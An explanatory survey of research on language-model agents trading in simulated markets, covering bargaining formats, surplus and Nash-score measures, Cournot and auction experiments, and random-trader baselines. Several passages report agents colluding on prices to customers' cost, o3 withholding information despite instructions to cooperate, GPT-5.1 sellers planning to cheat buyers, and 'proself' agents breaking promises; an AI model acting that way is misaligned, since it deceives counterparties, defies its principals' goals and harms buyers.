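# Language-model agents in simulated markets: trading, bargaining and cooperation

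## What a market task is and how its results are measured

A market task is a small simulated economy in which language models trade. A model that plays a buyer, seller, bidder or shopkeeper is called an agent, and it acts over many steps by sending messages, offers, bids or prices. The person or firm it trades for is its principal. In most tests the principal is fictional, and a few lines of instructions specify what each good is worth. Because the researchers set these values, they can calculate how much the agent earned and how much it could have earned.

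Economists also care about the results because AI agents could lower transaction costs, which are the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help determine what a firm buys on the market and what it does for itself. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that they are often costs of human labour, and that agents could do the same work at very low marginal cost. Classic models of bargaining, for example, assume that both parties want to finish quickly because haggling takes up their time. An agent uses computing power instead, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them very early, for example in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027.

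Shahidi and colleagues consider the net effect on welfare an empirical question. When applying for jobs takes little effort, applications can swamp employers, and firms may respond to clever shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. The savings also depend on agents negotiating competently, which market tasks can test.

### From human traders to language models

The method is much older than the models. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people traded in a double auction, a market in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks, and compatible pairs trade. Each person knew only their own reservation price: the most a buyer would pay, or the least a seller would accept. Nobody knew the price at which supply and demand would balance, yet trading moved towards it. According to Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior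 of LLMs*, who reran the experiment with language models, the spread of Smith's prices around that balance fell from 11.8% to 3.5% over five rounds. (Three decades later Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled such markets with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that bid at random within their means.)

Traders have little to discuss in a double auction, but in the board game Colored Trails, players negotiate before they move. *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) introduced the game for people and computer programs. A player enters a coloured square by paying a chip of that colour, and often needs chips that somebody else holds. In these experiments, the players' agreements were not binding. When players' scores depended only on their own performance, theory predicted that they would exchange no chips, but the 208 students who took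 part cooperated anyway. They were told to maximise their own score, not to beat the others, and most tests of language models keep that rule. A trade that raises both players' scores is always worth making under this rule, but may not be for a player who wants to finish ahead. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) has since rebuilt the game for language models.

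*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) brought market tasks to language models at scale through NegotiationArena, a platform on which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2 exchanged goods, split a sum of money and haggled over a price. GPT-3.5 misread its goal in a fifth of its buyer-seller games and tried to sell at exactly its production cost. The models and their scores are now dated, but the game formats are less so.

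### How a language model becomes a trader

A language model produces text and nothing else. To make it trade, researchers write a program that runs the market and calls the model whenever its turn comes. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, print the prompts (the texts that the model receives) for their experiments. In price bargaining the prompt contains:

- the agent's role and private value, with its payoff as a formula: for a seller, the price minus the cost;
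- whatever the agent may know about the other side;
- the objective, which is to maximise its own expected payoff, with no extra reward for agreement or fairness;
- the current offer, the conversation so far and the number of messages left;
- the legal actions: propose a price, accept or reject.

The model returns a decision, a price, a public message and a short private rationale. The program checks that the move is legal, forwards the public part and calls the other model. The model sending the last message can only accept or reject, so a limit of two messages reduces the negotiation to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Turn order and message limits can therefore give one side an advantage unrelated to its skill.

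An agent's budget is separate from its private value. The buyer in NegotiationArena holds 100 units of play money but values the object at 60, so it can afford to pay 80 but would lose 20 by doing so. Erdogan and colleagues block loss-making deals in bargaining and record no trade, whereas Struski and colleagues allow them and record the loss.

Conversation adds another difficulty, because a price mentioned in it may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each agent six commands that the program can execute. One makes a binding offer, one answers an offer, and one sends a non-binding message. The other three look up past prices, wait, or quit. The seller posts a list price, the buyer responds, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds.

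Some prompts also include advice. Bergemann and colleagues recommend aggressive opening offers and progressively smaller concessions. The prompt in Erdogan and colleagues' exchange game sets out a six-step procedure that begins with the arithmetic for each candidate trade. Good results under such prompts are partly due to the person who wrote the prompt.

### Four common formats

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes interactions between language-model agents by their players, strategies, payoffs and information. Most market tasks combine these elements in one of four ways.

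In price bargaining, a seller and a buyer negotiate over one item until one of them accepts or leaves, or the turns run out. Their reservation prices, the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, are usually private. In a third of the cases Bergemann and colleagues use to compare models, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so the correct outcome is no deal.

In an exchange of several goods, two agents hold different quantities of the goods, value them differently and propose swaps. Erdogan and colleagues make the holdings public, keep each agent's valuations private in their basic condition, and allow eight messages in total.

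In auctions, agents submit bids instead of conversing. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) covers three auctions with a single seller: first-price (the winner pays its own bid), second-price (the winner pays the runner-up's bid) and ascending clock (the price climbs until one bidder remains). Double auctions, which have several buyers and sellers, either collect all prices at once or run continuously. Erdogan and colleagues have three buyers and three sellers submit one price each, simultaneously. The program pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Struski and colleagues run a continuous market with eleven traders on each side. The program calls on traders in random order, and a bid at least as high as the lowest standing ask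 trades immediately.

The fourth format is a shop with customers, in which one agent runs a business for months of simulated time. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a supermarket for 180 days, setting prices, restocking, picking suppliers, reading customer feedback and monitoring its cash. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 vending machines over the same period, and *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) adds haggling with suppliers. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents act as the farmers, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain, each seeking to increase its own net income.

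### What a price does to the surplus

Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. The gains from trade, or surplus, are 100 − 40 = 60. A sale at any price between 40 and 100 creates the full 60, and the price determines only how the two sides split it. At a price of 50, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 50, while at 70 each gains 30.

The Nash score, after the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, measures how even the division is. It multiplies the two gains and scales the product so that an equal split scores 1. With buyer's value *v*, seller's cost *c* and price *p*, it is

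4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)².

A price of 50 gives 4 × 50 × 10 / 3,600 = 0.56, and a price of 70 gives 4 × 30 × 30 / 3,600 = 1. No deal scores 0. The score doesn't show which side gained more, since a price of 90 reverses the gains from a price of 50 and also scores 0.56. Very lopsided deals score low even when they create the full surplus of 60. A price of 41 does so but scores only 0.07, barely more than no deal. An average Nash score therefore depends on both how often agents agree and how evenly they divide the surplus, so it should be reported with the agreement rate.

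### When the better trade for one is the worse trade for both

When a deal covers several goods, its terms can change the size of the surplus as well as its division. Suppose A holds two units of good X and B holds two units of good Y. A values each unit of X at 2 and each unit of Y at 3. B values each unit of X at 8 and each unit of Y at 2. Each unit of X that moves to B adds 6 to the surplus, and each unit of Y that moves to A adds 1.

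| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two X for two Y | 6 − 4 = 2 | 16 − 4 = 12 | 14 |
| One X for two Y | 6 − 2 = 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 |

A prefers the second, smaller trade, in which it keeps an X worth 2 to A and 8 to B, although this lowers the joint gain by 6. This is rational for A, because its instructions concern only its own payoff. If B could also pay A 3 in money as part of the larger trade, A would end with 5 and B with 9, and both would do better than under the even split. The game has no money, so A does best by holding out for the smaller trade.

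The realised share of gains is the gains that the agents achieved divided by the largest gains possible in that market. It is 14/14, or 100%, for the first trade and 8/14, or 57%, for the second, though an observer who cared most about equality would still choose the second. Researchers compute the largest possible gains from everybody's true values. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when values are private, no voluntary and unsubsidised trading procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade, so a share below 100% does not by itself prove that an agent made a mistake.

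### Why the measures disagree about who did best

Total gains, their division, the agreement rate and individual profit measure different things, and the same agents can rank differently on each. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a price against the same simulated counterpart. The figures below come from cases where a profitable deal was possible.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus over all cases |
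|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining room per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Among the models, Doubao closes the most deals, GLM takes the most from each deal, and Claude comes first overall because the last column is the product of the other two, though its lead over GLM is within the margin of error. The one-line rule in the bottom row ties for the highest agreement rate, which is a problem for anyone who reports agreement rates alone.

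The agreement rate and the evenness of the split can move in opposite directions, even for a single model. Erdogan and colleagues told two copies of Grok 4.7 either only that a profitable price existed or each other's exact values. Sharing the exact values raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but the Nash score among completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17 because one side took nearly all of the gains.

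Counting wins can also mislead because a model can win more often than another yet have a lower average payoff. In the exchange game of Bianchi and colleagues, a player won by ending with more resources than its opponent. GPT-4 won more often than Claude 2.1 when each moved second, but its average payoff was 1.38, compared with 2.45 for Claude 2.1.

Traders pursuing their own profit can also reduce the market's total gains. Struski and colleagues filled each of their markets with copies of one model. By the fifth round, the small GPT-5.4 mini realised 91% of the possible gains, against 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67% for the full GPT-5.4. The full GPT-5.4 traders tried to protect their own margins by improving their offers a cent at a time, and they traded too little because buyers and sellers often never agreed on a price.

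An agent can get both good terms and frequent deals. In the 15,000 negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five models, the top model had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. It opened far above cost and then conceded step by step. In *E-Commerce Bench*, however, the agents that took the most per deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until talks collapsed. Whether tough bargaining works probably depends on how long the other side keeps negotiating, which is often a setting in the simulator.

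Delay and running costs can also change the ranking. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports efficiency both with and without a discount for each round of talks. If each round reduces the remaining surplus by 5%, a surplus of 60 is worth about 36 after ten rounds. A shop's profit has no natural maximum, so the figure means little without a comparison. Shi and colleagues compare five models with a rule-based stock-keeping program, which earns more than four of them. Their ranking of the models changes when they divide returns by the cost of running each model.

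## Competitive, cooperative and mixed settings

Whether a market task is competitive or cooperative depends on how the agents' payoffs are related. The tone of their messages is a poor guide, since two agents can be polite even when one gains only what the other loses.

In a competitive setting, each agent's payoff is its own gain minus the other agent's. The two payoffs add up to zero, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. In a cooperative setting, both agents have the same payoff, usually the sum of their gains. When each agent's payoff is only its own gain, the setting is usually mixed-motive, because the agents gain by cooperating but disagree over how to divide the gain.

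Psychologists sort people's preferences in much the same way in the theory of social value orientation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) applies this theory to the reasoning of language models. It distinguishes competitive players, who maximise the difference between their own payoff and others'; prosocial players, who maximise the joint outcome; and individualistic players, who maximise their own payoff.

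### One exchange under three scoring rules

In the earlier exchange, A holds two units of X, B holds two units of Y, and each values the other's good more than its own.

| Outcome | A's own gain | A's lead over B | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two X for two Y | 2 | −10 | 14 |
| One X for two Y | 4 | 0 | 8 |

If A's payoff is its own gain, A should hold out for trading one X for two Y, as before, but accept two for two as a last offer, because a gain of 2 is better than nothing. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer "extractive" when it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the total. A's demand to keep one X would be extractive if B had already offered two for two. If the payoff is the sum of both agents' gains, A should accept two for two at once, and B has good reason to propose it.

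If A's payoff is its lead over B, A should refuse the two-for-two trade, which would leave it 10 behind, and it has no reason to prefer the other trade to no trade. B's lead is the negative of A's, so any trade that puts one agent ahead puts the other behind. Two agents who care only about their lead can therefore miss out on all 14 units of possible gain.

Self-interested agents, by contrast, can cooperate. A and B both prefer either trade to none when each one's payoff is its own gain. Most trade is like this. Even when a buyer and a seller haggle over a single price, their interests are completely opposed only once a deal is certain. Until then, pushing too hard can lose them a deal that would benefit both.

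Payoffs can also lie between these cases. Hao and colleagues write a mixed payoff as α times the agent's own payoff plus (1 − α) times a shared one. If the shared payoff is the sum of gains, two for two is worth 2α + 14(1 − α) to A, and one for two is worth 4α + 8(1 − α). The larger trade is better for A when α is below 0.75, meaning that A puts more than a quarter of the weight on the total. Most trading tests set α to 1 for every agent, and the mixed motives come from the overlap between the agents' interests.

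### Payoff, instruction and interdependence

The payoff rule determines how the program scores an agent. The instruction is the goal stated in the prompt. Interdependence is how much each agent loses if the other refuses to deal. Tests often change all three together, for example by comparing agents told to "work together" for a common score with agents told to "maximise profit" for separate ones. Nobody can then tell which change made the difference.

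Unless researchers train a language model on its results, its payoff can affect its choices only through the text it reads, so its instructions can set a different goal from its payoff rule. Interdependence is separate from both. If A could get two Y for one X from somebody else, it could turn B down without loss, even though its payoff rule and prompt would be the same. In Colored Trails, interdependence varies with the board. A player can reach its goal with its own chips on some boards but needs somebody else's on others.

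*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a hard case, in which agents gain nothing individually by following their instructions. Ten copies of a model each hold information that others need for their tasks. Sending a piece costs nothing, the sender keeps a copy, and only the recipient earns revenue from the finished task. All the agents are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue, so an agent that follows the prompt should send whatever the others request. An agent maximising only its own revenue gains nothing by either sending or refusing, and only an agent trying to earn more than the others has a reason to refuse.

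A simple program that requests, sends and submits everything as soon as it can completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that figure, o3-mini reached 50%, and the more capable o3 reached 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the work at a time. When the program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks. When the program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. In its private notes, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for in the game.

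Unwillingness may not explain the whole shortfall. The model o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17% of the ceiling when the program sent the requests, perhaps because many more arrived at once.

Yadav and colleagues then tried changing either the payoff or the instruction. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's output by 191%, while a prompt that spelled out the best policy raised it by 83%. GPT-5-mini's output rose more with the clearer prompt (99%) than with the bonus (75%). The models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the results show that the same poor score can have different causes in different models, and that telling models to cooperate does not by itself make the setting cooperative.

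### Two firms that choose quantities

Many experiments on mixed motives use a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Two firms make the same good and choose their quantities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, at the same time. The total then sets the price. Suppose the price is 15 minus the total quantity and production costs nothing. Firm 1 earns

*x*₁(15 − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

For any quantity *x*₂ that firm 2 chooses, firm 1 earns the most by choosing *x*₁ = (15 − *x*₂)/2. The same formula with the firms swapped gives firm 2's best reply. Both firms are choosing their best reply only when each chooses 5. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its own quantity alone. The price is then 5 and each firm earns 25.

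If the firms maximise their joint profit instead, they choose the total *X* that makes *X*(15 − *X*) largest, which is 7.5, or 3.75 each. The price rises to 7.5 and each firm earns 28.1. If each firm maximises its profit lead over the other, its payoff is (*x*₁ − *x*₂)(15 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), and its best quantity is 7.5 whatever the rival does. Together they then produce 15, so the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

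| Each firm maximises | Quantity per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead over the other | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own profit | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| The sum of profits | 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 |

The joint optimum is hard to sustain. If one firm stays at 3.75, the other can raise its quantity to 5.625 and earn 31.6, which leaves the first with 21.1. Self-interested firms that meet only once should therefore end up producing 5 each. Firms that meet repeatedly can earn more, because a firm that overproduces may face retaliation later.

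The joint optimum here takes only the firms into account, so cooperation between sellers can be collusion from the buyers' point of view. Moving from the equilibrium to the joint optimum gives the firms 6.25 more in total, while their customers lose 21.9, measured as the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay.

### Gemini agents between the equilibrium and the joint optimum

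*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used these two reference points to judge agents run by Gemini Pro. Each agent had its own session and could not see the other's reasoning. The agents played the Cournot game with the numbers above and a network resource allocation game. In the second game, an operator divides a fixed capacity among bidders in proportion to their bids, and each bidder pays what it bid.

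In the two-agent version of the resource game, the whole capacity is worth 2 to either agent. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, and each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but keep 0.9. Together, the bidders do best when both bid the same amount and as little as possible. Lower bids only transfer money from the operator to the bidders, since the capacity is worth 2 in total either way.

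Yao and colleagues compared several prompts, telling agents in each to maximise their own utility. Agents told to consider only the current round went to the equilibrium. Those told to seek the highest total over all rounds changed their actions very slowly, and where they ended up depended on their random first moves. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, play was unstable and seemed to shift between short-term and long-term behaviour.

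The prompt that produced cooperation gave much more guidance. It explained that if everyone lowers their bids by the same factor, everyone keeps the same share and pays less. It then described a strategy of bidding well below the equilibrium as a signal, matching a low bid, and punishing an opponent who takes advantage. The agents approached and then reached the bidders' joint optimum over three successive ten-round trials.

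In one example, agent 1 had bid 0.1 and agent 2 had bid 0.2, earning about 0.57 and 1.13 respectively. Agent 1 noted that it was still earning more than the equilibrium profit of 0.50 and kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage agent 2 to lower its own. If agent 2 bid 0.2 again, agent 1's best reply would have been about 0.43, for a profit of about 0.93, so agent 1 was giving up profit in that round to earn more in later ones. It also accepted earning half as much as its rival, which an agent concerned with staying ahead would not do.

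According to the abstract, agents tend to cooperate when they have multi-round prompts and know that the game is not zero-sum. The experiments support a narrower claim, because a plain multi-round prompt was not enough and the prompt that worked already described the cooperative strategy. The agents carried out that strategy competently, but finding it themselves would have been better evidence of strategic skill.

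Yao and colleagues do not state which prompt produced the Cournot run. Both agents began at the equilibrium quantity of 5. In round 2, agent 1 cut its quantity to 4, which lowered its own profit from 25 to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. Agent 2 then came down to 4, and by round 5 both were at 3.75, the quantity that maximises their combined profit. In round 6 the researchers forced the opponent up to 5.625, the most profitable deviation, and agent 1 retaliated with 5. When they forced the opponent down to 2.5 in the next round, agent 1 returned to 3.75. Cooperation decayed towards the end, as one agent moved up to 4.5 in round 9 and an agent played 5.25, the exact best reply to 4.5, in the final round.

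Yao and colleagues explain this with a formula in which each agent puts one weight on the other's profit and a second on keeping their actions similar. In the Cournot game, the first weight is 0 at the equilibrium and 1 at the joint optimum. A weight of −1 would give the lead-maximising quantity of 7.5. They connect the weights to fairness, which the agents mention in their reasoning. But they calculate the weights from the quantities the agents chose, so the formula describes how the agents behaved without showing why. A weight that falls to 0 in the last round, when the other agent can no longer retaliate, looks more like long-term self-interest than concern for the other.

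With more than two agents, cooperation survived when everyone could see each individual action. When the agents saw only the total, they acted erratically, although a firm needs only the total to calculate its profit. When one of two agents valued the good much more than the other, both switched abruptly to their selfish best replies.

Agents can also move towards the joint optimum without a hint to cooperate. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, gave GPT-4 and other older models only feedback on past production, prices and profits. Against programs that always played the equilibrium or the best reply, GPT-4 chose close to the best quantity. Against other language models, it produced less than the equilibrium quantity, and prices sometimes reached twice the equilibrium level. Because GPT-4's behaviour depended on its opponent, a fixed habit of underproducing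 cannot fully explain these results.

### Changing only the stated goal

Other experiments keep the market and the payoffs fixed and change the sentence that states the agent's goal. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) does this in a market for expert services, where the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not. GPT-5.1 plays four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and solving it is worth 10. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A seller can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Buyers who stay out of the market get 1.6.

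With no rules against cheating and a single round of trade, the results over 50 markets per goal were as follows.

| Sellers' stated goal | Average prices, cheap and expensive | Buyers who entered | What sellers planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 5 and 7 | None | Always cheat |
| None stated | 5 and 8 | None | Always cheat |
| Fairness towards the buyer | 4 and 8 | None | Mostly honest |
| Total payoff of both | 2 and 6 | Almost all | Honest |

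When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered under every goal. The market's total income could then reach at most 384. It was between 150 and 320 with sellers whose goal was their own payoff or who had no goal, depending on which, and on whether buyers could recognise sellers from one round to the next. It was 340 to 350 with sellers who had either of the other goals.

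The extra income went overwhelmingly to buyers, who earned 405 under the total-payoff goal while sellers lost 60. A price only moves money from buyer to seller, so a seller who wants the largest total has no reason to set it lower than needed to attract buyers. GPT-5.1 seems to have acted as if the goal were to be generous. Under the fairness goal, sellers often gave the expensive treatment for small problems, which wastes 4 each time but narrows the gap between the two payoffs. Erlei and Meub used one model and one wording per goal, so a different wording of "fair" might well have had a different effect.

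Changing everybody's goal can matter more than changing one agent's. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran a negotiation in which six parties with private score sheets discuss a building project. When all six were told to be greedy instead of compromising, the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-72B reached an acceptable deal fell from 85% to 15%, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 55% to 50%. Oddly, GPT-4o mini reached more deals (90%) when one party was told to prevent a deal. Each figure comes from only 20 runs of small, older models, so the results suggest only that a stated goal can affect different models quite differently.

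Experiments with a pure relative-profit goal are harder to find. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) comes closest. It uses Port of Mars, a game in which players trade resources and share the upkeep of a habitat. Its prompts set each agent's goal as an angle, with 0° for concern for oneself and 90° for concern for the others' average reward. The goal of maximizing only one's lead over the others would be −45°. Agents at −15° spent three blocks of time per round on upkeep, compared with seven for agents at 60°. Agents with lower angles also rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered.

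Instructing an agent to be selfish does not reliably make it richer. In the exchange experiments in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), "proself" agents often delivered less than they had promised and ended with resources worth 300 on average, against 343 for "prosocial" agents. This compares two societies, so a single selfish agent among prosocial ones might have done better.

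Small changes in prompt wording can affect results even when the goal stays the same. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews a pricing experiment with two prompts that both ask for long-run profit. One adds a reminder that lower prices sell more units, and the other stresses profitability again. The second prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, even though the agents given it already had the information that lower prices sell more.

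Sellers' time horizons also affect prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient seller and one that considered only immediate profit set lower prices than two patient sellers did, though still above the competitive level.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points, although the payoffs are identical. The researchers based this estimate on rates they reconstructed from earlier publications, so direct experiments would be stronger evidence.

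Telling agents not to collude can raise prices. *Position* (2026) reports on a small DeepSeek model in a two-seller market where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93. The average price was $1.67 when the model was told to maximise profit. Adding "avoid collusion" raised the average to $1.90, but profits fell. High prices with low profits suggest confusion more than a successful agreement.

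Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put a written ban on collusion into the prompts of Cournot firms run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 90 runs, the ban made no reliable difference. A system of warnings, fines and suspensions, which changed the payoffs, cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Under their condition for deterrence, the chance of a penalty times its size must be at least the extra profit from colluding. In the two-firm example above, that extra profit is about 3.1 per firm per round, so with a one-in-four chance of detection the penalty would have to be at least 12.5.

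## Strategic skill and scripted behaviour

In the Cournot markets, GPT-4 chose different quantities against different opponents, while the Gemini agents that cooperated followed a strategy described in their prompt. Both approaches worked, but an agent that adjusts to its opponents is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar market.

Strategic skill means choosing actions that suit the payoffs and the other agents, and adjusting when either changes. Scripted behaviour means following a fixed rule whatever the others do, whether the rule comes from code, a prompt or training. One good result can't distinguish the two, because a fixed rule may happen to suit the test market. Researchers need to test the agent in at least two situations where the best actions differ.

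### Three hard cases

When a buyer always proposes the midpoint between the two opening offers, the Nash score depends on how high the seller opens. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. If the buyer opens at 50 and the seller at 90, they agree on 70, for a perfect Nash score of 1. But a seller who knows about the buyer's habit can open at 140 and sell at 95, which reduces the buyer's gain from 30 to 5.

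Offering an even split can still be a good choice against opponents who favour it. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aglan (2026) describe a rule-based program that they entered in a competition on GLEE, a platform where agents divide pots of money, negotiate prices and persuade buyers. Its opponents were people, language-model agents and the organisers' programs. Each game's score depends on how the agent's payoff ranks among those of others who played the same role in the same game. In one group of bargaining games, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers of exactly half the pot but only 61% of offers of 48%, so conceding the extra 2% of the pot was well worth it.

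However, a copy of the program that always opened with an even split, and also accepted lower offers early on, scored about 2.4 percentile points lower per game than unchanged copies. Srivastava and Aglan then kept the even split only for the kinds of game where it had helped.

An agent that always opens high is harder to judge, because opening high is often the right strategy. Suppose a seller has a cost of 40 and knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. If the seller can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, a price of 95 brings an average profit of 55 × 5/60 = 4.6, because the buyer's value is rarely that high. A price of 70 brings 30 × 30/60 = 15. With ten rounds and a patient buyer, the seller loses little profit by opening at 95, since it can lower the price later.

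A skilled seller would therefore open lower when there is less time to negotiate. Bergemann and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds and recommended aggressive openings in the prompt. Their best model may have opened high because that was a sensible choice or only because the prompt recommended it.

Reciting the known solution of a famous game can look even more like skill. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved a game in which two players take turns to propose a division of a pot that loses value with every round. If the proposer's money keeps a fraction *a* of its value from one round to the next, and the other player's keeps a fraction *b*, the proposer should demand

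(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

of the pot, and the other player should accept at once. With *a* = 0.95, the proposer should get 51% if *b* is also 0.95 but 83% if *b* is 0.8.

An agent that recites this formula responds to the payoffs but assumes that its opponent has done the same calculation. Srivastava and Aglan estimate that the least the typical automated opponent in one set of games would accept was 28% of the pot if its money lost a fifth of its value each round, and just over half if its money kept its value. Patience therefore mattered much less than the theory implies. When they replayed recorded games with a version of their program that used only equilibrium calculations, it scored 5 to 8 percentile points per game lower than the full program, even in games where the record fixed every response. A version that only proposed and accepted even splits fell short by about as much.

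The full program finished 26th of 71 ranked accounts without calling a language model during play. Code determines each of its moves, but the move depends on how fast each side's money shrinks, what the opponent has already rejected and what similar opponents accept, so the program is not scripted in the sense used here. Language models are computer programs too, so it is more useful to distinguish agents by which changes they respond to. Srivastava and Aglan's program responds to a stubborn opponent, but it could not play a game with new rules until somebody rewrote it.

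### Code, prompts and training

Scripted behaviour is easiest to recognise when it comes from code. Test designers write scripted opponents, as well as fallback moves for when a model breaks the rules or runs out of time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, ran five agents through 298,357 GLEE games. Their agents combined fixed economic policies with calls to Claude Sonnet 5, and code supplied the move whenever the model's answer was missing, late or illegal. Part of such an agent's score is due to its programmers, and a log of whether each move came from the model or the code would show how much.

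A prompt can describe a script in ordinary language, such as the signalling strategy in Yao and colleagues' experiments or the six-step procedure in Erdogan and colleagues' exchange game. Researchers can measure the script's effect by running the same market without it, as Yao and colleagues did with their plainer prompts.

Scripts learned in training are the hardest to find because the test materials do not contain them. A model may have been trained on many accounts of a famous game, or it may have learned a habit such as answering every offer with a slightly better one. An agent may be following such a script if its behaviour stays the same when the payoffs change, or changes when they do not.

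### Traders who bid at random

A market can realise a high share of the possible gains from trade even when its traders have almost no skill. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, showed this with the random traders mentioned earlier. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the idea came from a course on program trading, where students had to write trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a one-line strategy in which a buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value, and a seller asks a random amount between its cost and 200. The results surprised them so much that they spent months looking for errors in their software.

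According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, the published experiment had twelve traders and five patterns of supply and demand. It compared random traders who could not make losses with business students and with random traders who could make losses.

1. In this double auction, the students realised about 99% of the possible gains.
2. Random traders who could not trade at a loss also realised about 99%, with the same values and rules.
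3. These traders did not seek profit, remember or learn. Gode and Sunder knew this because they had written the code.
4. Apart from avoiding losses, then, traders need no skill for a market of this kind to be efficient.
5. Random traders who could make losses did worse, so the ban on losses matters.
6. The ban is part of the discipline that the market imposes. Most of the efficiency therefore comes from the market's structure and not from the traders.

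Critics have mainly disputed the last step and asked how far the second one generalises. The first four steps are enough to show that high efficiency in a double auction is not evidence of skill.

An example in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) helps to explain the result. Buyers value one unit each at 140, 125, 110, 95, 80, 65 and 50. Sellers' costs are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The largest possible total gain is 360, which the market achieves if the six highest-value buyers trade with the six lowest-cost sellers, regardless of who trades with whom or at what price. If the buyer with a value of 50 replaces the one with a value of 65, the total gain falls by only 15, or about 4%.

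Random bidding also tends to match sellers with the buyers who value the good most, because those buyers can bid higher than the others. Sunder calculates how much the rules contribute in the worst case. The realised share can fall towards zero if the seller picks a buyer without regard to price, but it cannot fall below 75% on average if bids are binding and the highest bid wins.

A simple case shows where the 75% comes from. One unit costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at 1, and a great many others value it at β, which is less than 1. All of them bid at random between zero and their value. With so many of the others bidding, their highest bid is almost exactly β. The first buyer beats it with probability 1 − β, and otherwise the unit goes to somebody who values it at β. The expected gain is

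(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²,

which is lowest at β = ½, where it equals 0.75. If β is small, the wrong buyer rarely wins, and if β is large, the mistake costs little. Letting sellers post random asks as well raises the minimum to 81%, provided that traders get repeated chances to bid. With a single round it is only 50%.

### Objections to the random-trader result

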